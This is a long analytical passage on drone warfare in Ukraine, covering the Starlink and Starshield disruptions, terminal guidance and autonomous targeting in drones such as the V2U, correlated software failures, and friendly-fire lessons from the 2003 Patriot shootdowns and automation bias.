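This was close to a natural experiment, because one army lost an important link within days and kept its other weapons. But in the same weeks the weather shifted, both armies moved troops, and on 10 February the Russian authorities began to slow Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video. They later postponed the slowdown in the war zone (Kolomychenko, 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*).

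Estimates of the effect vary widely. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that drone attacks on the southern front fell by up to 15 per cent, but acknowledged that the weather and Russian deployments had also changed. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective. Censor.net's *Biletskyi in interview with Independent* shows that this figure is an estimate by one commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi. Neither account says how he arrived at it. A Ukrainian drone operator told the BBC that Russia had lost half its capacity to attack, according to Newser's *Musk's Starlink Cut Leaves Russian Forces Scrambling*.

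Combat engagements were roughly at their normal level in the week after 1 February. Ukraine's General Staff recorded no more than 200 on any of those seven days, and The Insider reported that the average for January and February was around 180 a day. The often-cited drop from 338 engagements on 1 February is misleading as evidence of a collapse in Russian attacks, because that day was unusually busy.

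The evidence is better for the long-range drones. Rubikon, the elite Russian drone unit that had been publishing videos of strikes deep behind the front, stopped giving specific locations for its strikes after 4 February. Ukrainian troops also reported that the Molniyas attacking their supply routes in Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. Rubikon may simply have become more secretive, but the change is consistent with the troops' reports.

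Losing Starlink could have a large effect on the drones that used it but only a small effect on the total number of drone attacks, because most Russian drones near the front didn't use Starlink and the basic Shahed needs no operator. If one drone attack in seven had depended on Starlink, losing all of those attacks would have cut the total by about 14 per cent.

The loss also disrupted Russian command posts, which had used Starlink to watch live drone video and direct small groups of infantry. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, called it a disaster for Russia and said assaults had stopped in many areas. A Russian deputy defence minister said it had made no difference to drone units, but pro-war Russian bloggers ridiculed such official statements. Kolomychenko correctly predicted that command would become less efficient but would not collapse, because Russian troops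 still had radios and cables.

Ukrainian forces advanced in the south in February, and estimates of their gains in a single week range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres. NATO officials linked the advance to SpaceX's cut-off. OSW dates the attack to 8–9 February, a few days after the cut-off, but a later study by the Institute for the Study of War puts the start of the wider operation in late January, before SpaceX acted. The cut-off probably helped, but The Insider notes that Ukraine had also moved large numbers of troops to the area.

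### How far Russia has recovered

Russian troops first tried to get their terminals working again. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and Ukrainian officials said that Russians had also pressured the families of prisoners of war to do so. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services, through which they collected data on 2,420 Russian terminals, including the locations of many, and earned almost $6,000.

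By 9 February Russia was sending large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. These satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, so the signal takes longer, and the dishes are large enough to reveal a command post. Russian troops complained in a review that anyone who saw the dish would know there were people there to shoot.

For drones, Russia relied more on mesh networks, in which each drone passes the signal on to the next. An enemy has to break several connections to isolate one drone, but the network works only while enough drones with the right modems are in the air. Russian drones also use local SIM cards to connect to Ukrainian mobile phone networks. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* describes this as a gap that the approved list for Starlink did nothing to close.

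Russia is now building its own satellite network, Rassvet. In November, Flynn (2026) reported in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia was already using the network for military communications over Ukraine. Russia had put up 32 satellites by then, compared with more than 10,000 for Starlink (UNN, *Russia is already using its Starlink equivalent, "Rassvet," over Ukraine*, 2026). A security expert quoted in the UNN article said the network provided at least two good periods a day, each lasting more than an hour. Russia can plan attacks for those periods, even though they may cover only a little over 8 per cent of the day.

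NV's *Russia launches 16 more Rassvet satellites that could guide missiles and drones* (2026) reported on 3 December that a further launch might bring the number of Rassvet satellites to 46. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) that Russia has been losing satellites faster than it can build them. The same day, Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found satellite equipment in a Molniya drone, a type Russia had earlier flown using Starlink. In February, the Institute for the Study of War had expected Russia to need at least half a year to restore some of what it had lost, an estimate that proved about right.

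### Ukraine's dependence on one company

The February restrictions also applied to Ukraine's ordinary Starlink terminals. Ukrainian crews could still fly fast drones by satellite because they could use Starshield, a military version that SpaceX provides under American government contracts. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield connections in Ukraine began to cut out without warning at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to 60 to 80 kilometres an hour and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

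Many of Ukraine's mid-range strike drones fly at about twice the October limit. A drone flying at 320 kilometres an hour needs about 19 minutes to reach a target 100 kilometres away, and at 160 it needs twice as long. If a drone has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the faster flight, and the danger grows with time in the air, its chance at half the speed is 0.8², or 64 per cent. Slower drones are also easier to shoot down, so the real chance is probably lower.

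On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 per cent below the previous month's average. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) takes this figure from Oko Gora, a Ukrainian group that counts hits from public sources. The figure covers only one day, when crews had no time to adapt, so it is weak evidence of the lasting effect. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. A pilot with the call sign Loza later described "a gradual loss of efficiency" to the Wall Street Journal, as his crew had to send more drones to hit each target.

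The limit also weakened the country's air defence. Ukraine's newest interceptor drones used Starshield to chase jet-powered Shaheds, and an interceptor flying at 160 kilometres an hour can't catch a jet from behind. Even in September, before the limit, Ukraine's air force said interceptions succeeded only about 60 per cent of the time against jet-powered drones, compared with more than 90 per cent against those with propellers.

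Full speed returned on 24 October. The limit was back by 12 November, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says*. At the end of the month, two military sources said it applied only over Russian-occupied territory (Kyiv Independent, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). SpaceX blamed a technical fault, according to Cook (2026), *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, but a fault is hard to reconcile with a limit that follows the area of Russian control.

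Nobody has accepted responsibility for the October slowdown. Musk said the US government controls Starshield. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown after speaking with Trump and others in the administration, while Reuters traced the order to the White House. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that and said such decisions were Musk's. Trump said neither the White House nor Musk was responsible. Ukraine therefore doesn't know whom to persuade. Encryption and better radios don't protect against this kind of disruption, because the company that runs the network can change how it works.

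There had been warnings that Ukraine could lose access to Starlink. Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive in the Kherson region, and in February 2025 the United States threatened to cut off the service unless Ukraine signed a minerals deal. But Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals by late 2025, and nothing else was as fast, cheap and easy to use.

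Alternatives to SpaceX's Starlink are improving slowly. Ukraine used HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, in an attack on the bridge between Russia and Crimea, but the service needs specialists on hand during each mission. Mesh networks can delay the video, and switching a drone to another system often means sending it back to the factory. The European Union doesn't expect its own satellite network until 2029. One Ukrainian maker has designed a drone with a top speed of 140 kilometres an hour to stay below Starlink's speed limit, but the drone would still depend on SpaceX.

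Russia's front did not collapse after the Starlink cut-off in February, but a complete shutdown would probably hurt Ukraine much more, because it relies on the service far more heavily, both for drones and for ordinary communication between units. Musk said in October that without Starlink "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately". An immediate collapse is far from certain, because FPV drones controlled by radio or fibre would keep flying.

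### Machines lost, watched or turned against their owners

Armies lose drones to jamming every day, and such losses are by far the best-documented result of attacks on control links. No reliable total exists because crews often can't tell whether the signal was lost to jamming, a broken part or a hill in the way.

Fewer cases of an enemy secretly watching are publicly known, partly because the watcher has good reason to keep quiet. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had used cheap software to record unencrypted video from American drones. In the most detailed recent case, Fenix, a Ukrainian cyber analysis centre, and the hacker group InformNapalm broke into the accounts of Russian soldiers and drone pilots and monitored their drone control systems for six months, according to Welsch.

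The operation gave Ukraine information on drone routes, which helped its air defence, and on command posts and launch sites, which its forces then attacked. By autumn 2025 Ukraine was sharing the findings with NATO countries. They indicated that Russia had used the drones that entered Poland that September to test whether it could steer attacks through mobile phone networks in Belarus. Much of this account comes from InformNapalm itself, so the claims about the operation's military value need caution. Welsch doesn't report that the hackers ever steered a Russian drone. Steering one would have alerted the Russians and probably ended six months of access.

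Taking control of a machine is harder than jamming its control link with noise, because the attacker has to send commands that the machine accepts as genuine, and encryption makes that difficult. The most famous alleged case is the American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone that Iran put on display, almost intact, in December 2011. Iranian officials said an electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that the team had jammed the drone's control link, which switched it to autopilot, and then spoofed its satellite position so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

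The RQ-170's condition supports Iran's story, since an uncontrolled crash would normally do more damage. But military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals that are very hard to imitate, and Iran hid the underside of the aircraft, which suggests a rough landing. In 2012, University of Texas researchers diverted a small civilian drone with false satellite signals. Their test showed that the method works on unencrypted receivers, but not whether Iran used it on the RQ-170. Neither Iran nor the United States has published flight data that would settle the question.

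Even by Iran's account, it captured the drone but did not attack anyone with it. The capture still did lasting damage because Iran copied the design. Israel said an Iranian drone it shot down in February 2018 was one of these copies. Soldiers in Ukraine also repair and reuse enemy drones they find on the ground. But there is no well-documented case of an enemy taking over a large armed drone in flight and using it to attack its owner.

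## Machines that finish the attack without a link

Terminal guidance lets a drone hit the target its operator chose even if jamming cuts the control link in the last seconds. A few weapons reportedly search for targets themselves, so jamming the control link does not affect them at any point in the flight.

### How software takes over from the pilot

The pilot flies the drone to the target area by video as usual. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone towards it. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, kept correcting the truck's outline as the view changed. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still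 nudge the drone towards a weaker part of the target while the link holds.

Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, and a remote pilot may have no control during that time. A drone that locked onto its target from 500 metres away no longer needs the pilot, so the target vehicle's crew has to rely on nets, smoke, guns or interceptors instead.

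Links also fail without jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal. CSIS reports video delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and hard turns sometimes cut a drone's Starlink connection, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

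A drone with terminal guidance is still vulnerable to jamming before lock-on, because the operator needs a clear picture until then. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, says in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that the better the jamming around a target, the better the link has to be for the operator to see it. A jammer that reaches beyond the lock-on distance can therefore stop the attack.

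CSIS found that the distance at which Ukrainian software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, a jammer needs about 11 times the power to be as effective at 1 kilometre as at 300 metres.

### How much more often the drones hit

The best-known figures come from CSIS's March 2025 study of Ukrainian forces, which reported that autonomous navigation raised drones' hit rate from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, and that one or two drones could often do a job that had taken eight or nine. CSIS based these figures on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the hit rates, but some of them sell the technology, and CSIS published no flight records.

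The two claims at least fit together. If each drone hits with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* drones hits is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

The table uses the middle of each range that CSIS reported, including 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots without terminal guidance.

| Drones sent | Ordinary pilot (*q* = 0.15) | Highly skilled pilot (*q* = 0.40) | Terminal guidance (*q* = 0.75) |
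|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| 2 | 28% | 64% | 94% |
| 4 | 48% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 8 | 73% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 9 | 77% | 99% | Over 99% |

An ordinary pilot needs between eight and nine drones for a 75 per cent chance of a hit, while one drone with terminal guidance is enough. The figures are consistent but may still be wrong, since an interviewee could have calculated one from the other. CSIS also says autonomous navigation makes success "three to four times more likely", but an increase from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold.

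Skilled pilots gain much less than beginners, since their hit rate would not quite double. The larger effect is on beginners, who can do better than experts used to. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. An army that loses experienced pilots can then replace them much faster, which makes attacks on drone crews less useful as a defence.

A hit in these figures means that the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it. But terminal guidance would be worth buying even if the interviewees exaggerated. At $500 per drone and a 15 per cent hit rate, each hit costs about $3,300 on average. A $300 guidance module raises the price per drone to $800, so it pays for itself if it lifts the hit rate to 24 per cent.

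In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology organisation, tested drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controller. To pass, a company needed two hits in at most three attempts. Six passed, according to LB.ua (2026).

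If every drone had a 75 per cent chance of hitting, a company would pass about 84 per cent of the time, so about six of the seven should have passed. The trial supports the CSIS figure only weakly, because a true hit rate of 60 per cent would also produce at least six passes nearly a quarter of the time. Combat is harder than a trial in which everyone knows the target is there.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gives no starting number. The increase could come entirely from having more of these drones, so it is evidence that terminal guidance is spreading but not that it is becoming more accurate.

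### The V2U

The Russian V2U is a small attack drone that can fly for up to an hour. Ukrainian specialists who took captured examples apart found a camera and a small Nvidia computer. They think the drone navigates by comparing the camera's images with stored photographs of the ground. Early examples also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which an operator could have used to steer them.

In September 2025 Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, wrote that he had seen a third captured V2U without a modem. It had no communications channel for a jammer to cut. He warned that such a drone could fly along a road or railway looking for something to attack, according to Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026). Ракурс's *Армия РФ начала применять по Харьковщине ударные дроны с искусственным интеллектом* reports that by late January 2026 prosecutors in the Kharkiv region knew of 16 V2U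 strikes there.

A missing modem proves that nobody steered the drone after launch. It doesn't prove that software chose the target, because the drone could have been flying to a fixed point that people had chosen. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already steering by stored photographs in the 1980s, as AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes. Clear proof would be a hit by a V2U without a modem on a vehicle that had moved after launch, together with a record of the software that guided the drone.

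### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated the attack, and several outlets have retold its findings.

Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had chosen the petrol station and that software was choosing the exact aim point, probably the propane tanks. None of the drones transmitted radio signals, and the wreckage had cameras but no antennas for an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* cautions that a drone without antennas might only be following a programmed route, which is also true of the V2U. But the Russians had not encrypted the onboard computer, so the investigators could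 read its code, which they said listed the kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

That code is better evidence than the missing antennas, but it has gaps. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Accounts differ on which drone contained the readable computer. Ukrainians handled all the physical evidence. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product, which anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars.

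Even if the investigators are right, this case is near the border between terminal guidance and an autonomous weapon. In Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, calls it a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting because people had chosen the station. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target.

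Under the American directive, the propane tanks at one named petrol station might count as a specific group that an operator had selected, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it looks more like an autonomous weapon.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building on its way to the station, so the deaths also don't seem to have come from a bad choice of target. A remote pilot could have made the same mistake, or seen the wall and turned away.

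### Whether full autonomy is already in use

Ukraine has made similar claims about its own drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck targets in Crimea with a drone that chose them itself and had no radio connection to a pilot, but that Ukraine was not mass-producing it. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told New Scientist about a one-off test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters were set to destroy whatever they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers, according to the Bulgarian article *Украински AI*. McAuliffe notes that the drones were reportedly programmed in advance, so it is uncertain whether the software selected the men.

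Such attacks seem to conflict with Ukraine's stated rules, which require a person to verify targets. Russian officials also speak of human control, but McAuliffe finds that they mean the ability to switch a weapon off or limit what it may attack, and that they don't insist that a person approve each target.

Several analysts still say that full autonomy hasn't arrived. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

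Much of this contradiction comes from using one phrase for two different things. End-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives a goal, then plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to attack it. The American directive defines an autonomous weapon only by whether it selects and attacks the target itself, which even the old Harpy arguably does. Under that definition, a V2U that follows a programmed road and dives at the first truck it recognises would be an autonomous weapon, even though people planned nearly the whole mission.

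By this narrower definition, Russia has probably used autonomous weapons in Ukraine, though no public case is beyond dispute. These weapons are still a tiny part of the threat to soldiers. There are 16 known V2U strikes in the Kharkiv region, while each army uses up hundreds of thousands of ordinary drones every month or two.

### What nobody can do once the link is gone

A drone that locks on from 500 metres away at 100 kilometres an hour hits 18 seconds later. If the link fails in that time, the operator can't call off the attack when a soldier surrenders or an ambulance stops beside the target, or correct the software if its lock slips from a tank to a shed behind it. This loss of control matters, but a person saw the target less than half a minute before impact, and artillery crews have no control over a shell for about as long after firing it.

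A V2U may fly for an hour after the last human decision. In that time, a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can enter the search area from 40 kilometres away, friendly troops may capture the road, or a ceasefire may begin. A specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres alone could suffer a system error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He therefore thinks operators will still be needed in the medium term.

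The army also gets no video back. The crew of an ordinary FPV drone usually knows roughly what went wrong, even if the picture cuts out at the end. When a drone without a link attacks a plywood tank, its owners may count the attack as a success unless a scout drone was watching. They may then send many more drones with the same weakness before anyone notices.

### What fools the software

Both armies use inflatable tanks, plywood guns and fake bunkers as decoys, and hide real equipment under smoke or heat-masking covers. Fog, rain, dust and darkness also make targets harder to recognise. If the 30 per cent loss that Steckler reports for models on small onboard computers applied directly to detection, a model that found 90 per cent of vehicles in the laboratory would find about 63 per cent from the air, even if no one tried to hide them.

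In a 2025 study, CSIS says both that software can pick out decoys that fool the human eye and that decoys confuse recognition algorithms. Both can be true, because software may notice details that a tired operator misses, but only if engineers have trained it on similar decoys. The Ukrainian defence ministry therefore tests its models on pictures of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, and developers have to keep retraining the models as the enemy changes its tricks.

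American Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, which showed how easily a trick can fool a system that wasn't trained to recognise it. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The engineers had trained the system to detect people walking, so it missed a moving box that would have made any human guard suspicious.

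More training data would help with boxes, but it can cause new errors. Steckler describes self-driving car developers who trained their software on crashes and found that it then swerved so violently that it caused more crashes.

Mistakes become more serious when software also chooses the target, because a drone that searches by itself has to reject every object that isn't a target, and there may be a great many.

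Any weapon that searches for rare targets among many civilian objects risks flagging many of those objects by mistake, even if its software has a low error rate. In a hypothetical case, a drone searches a road used by 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Its software recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian ones for military. It will flag 9 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its possible targets are wrong. The problem is worse in Ukraine because soldiers also drive ordinary cars and vans. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance kit, ZIR, that can recognise civilian cars and minivans as target types, but recognising a minivan doesn't establish who is inside.

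An enemy who captures the software can also study its weaknesses. The readable code from Zaporizhzhia showed which objects the Russian drones were looking for, which would help Ukraine hide propane tanks or build convincing fakes. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software partly to prevent this.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Scharre made the best-known argument about this danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which he wrote at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had earlier led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09. He judges a weapon by how much damage it could do before a person regains control. An autonomous weapon may repeat a mistake until it runs out of ammunition, whereas a person who approves every attack can stop after the first mistake.

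He also pointed out that people make different mistakes, so when one pilot misreads a picture, the next may read it correctly. Copies of one program respond to the same situation in the same way, so a bug, an enemy's trick or an unforeseen kind of weather can make a whole fleet fail together. His examples included the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, there will be about 10 mistakes a day, and almost never more than 20. If instead the drones share a software flaw that conditions trigger in all of them on 1 per cent of days, the average is still 10 mistakes a day, but in a typical 100 days all 1,000 mistakes happen on the same day. A commander who looked only at the average, or who had tested the drones on a few good days, would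 not detect the flaw.

Shared failures have already happened in less deadly forms. In 2007 CNN reported that several American F-22 fighters lost their navigation systems while crossing the International Date Line because of a shared software error. Their pilots followed tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Drones with the same error and no link would have had no pilot or operator to find another way back.

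Scharre's argument applies less strongly to one-way drones, because each can explode only once. The number of strikes can't exceed the number of drones launched, whereas a missile battery can keep firing. The argument also applies less to terminal guidance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, and this is a good example. If 1,000 operators each choose a target and the tracking software fails in smoke, most of the drones will miss. That could ruin the attack, but it wouldn't send 1,000 drones after the wrong targets.

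People can fail together too, especially when they share a faulty map or a bad order. Remotely controlled drones can also fail together if they depend on the same link. When Starshield connections slowed in October 2026, Ukrainian crews in many units lost drones at once, however well each pilot flew. Autonomy removes that danger but adds the risk of faulty targeting software. This is worse in one respect, because a drone that loses its link usually crashes or misses, while one with faulty software may accurately attack the wrong people.

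### Limits set before launch

People can reduce these risks by deciding before launch where, for how long and against what a weapon may act. A search area of 2 by 2 kilometres is a twenty-fifth the size of one of 10 by 10, and usually contains far fewer civilians. If the drone has to attack or give up within ten minutes, a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can enter the area in that time only if it starts within about 7 kilometres. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended.

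In a test reported in September 2026, a Swedish drone selected a target and bombed it, but relied on a map that a person had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

Limits on a drone's permitted area work only if it can determine its position correctly. Spoofing that shifts its apparent position also shifts the permitted area, perhaps onto a village. Camera navigation avoids spoofing but works poorly in fog and over ground that shelling has changed. An operator can't help when jamming has cut the link, so the drone needs a safe way to end its mission alone. Tight limits also make the weapon less useful, since armies want searching drones mainly for places where they don't know what they will find.

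Commanders can also launch the drones in small groups. If 20 drones go first and a scout drone's crew watches the results, a shared flaw causes 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. But launching this way gives the enemy time to react, and the crew still needs a working link to the scout drone.

Testing helps most with flaws that appear often. Testers need about 300 flights without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a drone fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The seven companies in Ukraine's September trial made at most 21 flights between them. Even 300 flights over the same dry field would reveal little about how a drone performs in snow, in smoke or against a new decoy. Testers therefore need varied conditions more than repeated flights, and they need people whose job is to fool the software.

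Using several different programs would stop one bug from affecting the whole fleet. Ukraine already has some of this variety, because many companies sell competing guidance modules. But separate teams often make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write programs for the same task, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

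CSIS found that Ukrainian developers rely heavily on the same kinds of open-source vision software, and that the defence ministry lets approved companies train their models on parts of one large military dataset. If an army divides 1,000 drones equally among three programs, a bug in one program affects about 333 drones, but a type of vehicle mislabelled in the shared training pictures could affect all 1,000.

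## Telling friend from foe

Friendly fire is much older than drones that attack without a control link. In the best-documented recent cases, air-defence crews and fighter pilots shot down their own side's crewed aircraft while watching for enemy missiles or drones.

### How a force recognises its own

| Method | How it works | How it fails | Extra difficulty with small drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder | One radio sends a coded question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer | Either device may be faulty, switched off or set to the wrong code | A transponder adds weight and cost, and its signal can reveal the drone |
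| Planned routes | Commanders tell air-defence crews where and when friendly aircraft will fly | Pilots run late or have to divert | Many separate crews launch at short notice |
| Shape and markings | A person looks at the aircraft or vehicle | Darkness, distance, captured equipment | Both armies fly some of the same models |
| Position reports | Units share positions over a data network | The network drops out or shows old positions | Many drone crews have no connection to the air-defence network |

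A correct transponder answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but failure to answer is weak evidence that it is hostile. If there are 100 friendly aircraft for every enemy one, and 2 per cent of the friendly ones fail to answer, there will be two silent friendly aircraft for every silent enemy one.

A former US Air Force pilot explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that a pilot who gets no friendly answer should usually go and look at the other aircraft, and should not fire merely because its transponder is off. But pilots can also misidentify aircraft by sight. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots did so over northern Iraq and shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people.

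Soldiers on the ground have far less time than pilots to tell friend from foe. An FPV drone can reach them within seconds after they notice it, before they can call another unit to ask whose it is.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system was mainly meant to stop short-range ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The United States and four allies deployed about 60 batteries, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary.

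In March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both men aboard. Two days later, according to SpaceNews, another battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to "ready". This precaution failed the following week, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the accidents.

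Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

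In an earlier account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) says instead that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for preventing another accident, because software that was better at recognising jets would have helped with a misclassified aircraft but not with a false missile track that interference had created.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get approval, but Iraq fired no more of them at the areas Patriot was defending, so no one died because of the restriction.

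### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. Friendly fire made up 18 per cent of engagements, but the units mistook a far smaller share of the aircraft they tracked for missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or nearly 4,600 for every Iraqi missile, and Patriot units shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

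The share of alarms that are false is:

*fN* / (*fN* + *M*)

*N* is the number of friendly sorties, *f* is the chance that a sortie causes a false alarm, and *M* is the number of real missiles, assuming the system detects them all. If *f* is 1 in 10,000, an illustrative figure, 41,000 sorties cause about four false alarms, in addition to the nine alarms caused by real missiles. Nearly a third of all alarms are then false, even though the system handles 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. Reducing that share to 1 per cent would require an *f* of about 1 in 450,000.

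Each aircraft could also fly past several Patriot batteries, any of which could misidentify it. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could lead to deaths.

The same system would be much safer in a war with 200 enemy missiles and only 100 friendly sorties. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then produce a false alarm in about one such war in a hundred, and automatic fire might well be the right choice. Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. In the Iran war, crews in the Gulf had to defend against mass attacks while many friendly jets were flying.

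### Why the crews trusted the system

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. A person may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or follow its wrong advice. The paper puts the Patriot accidents in the second group.

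Hawley traces the bias to decisions the Army made years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never covered this. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them in set drills. Its own board of inquiry later called the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

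Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which it can't fire until a person approves. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns even this into a fully automatic system, because people who approve every recommendation add a delay but no real check. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

A crew that checks alarms before launching can avoid many mistaken launches. In the example with about four false alarms and nine real ones, suppose the crew rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the real ones. The share of its launches prompted by false alarms then falls from 31 per cent to about 4 per cent.

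Hawley had already warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, so his argument is hard to dismiss as hindsight. But nobody has shown that a better-trained crew would have stopped either launch in the time available. Hawley doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still favours automatic fire against attacks too large for people to handle.

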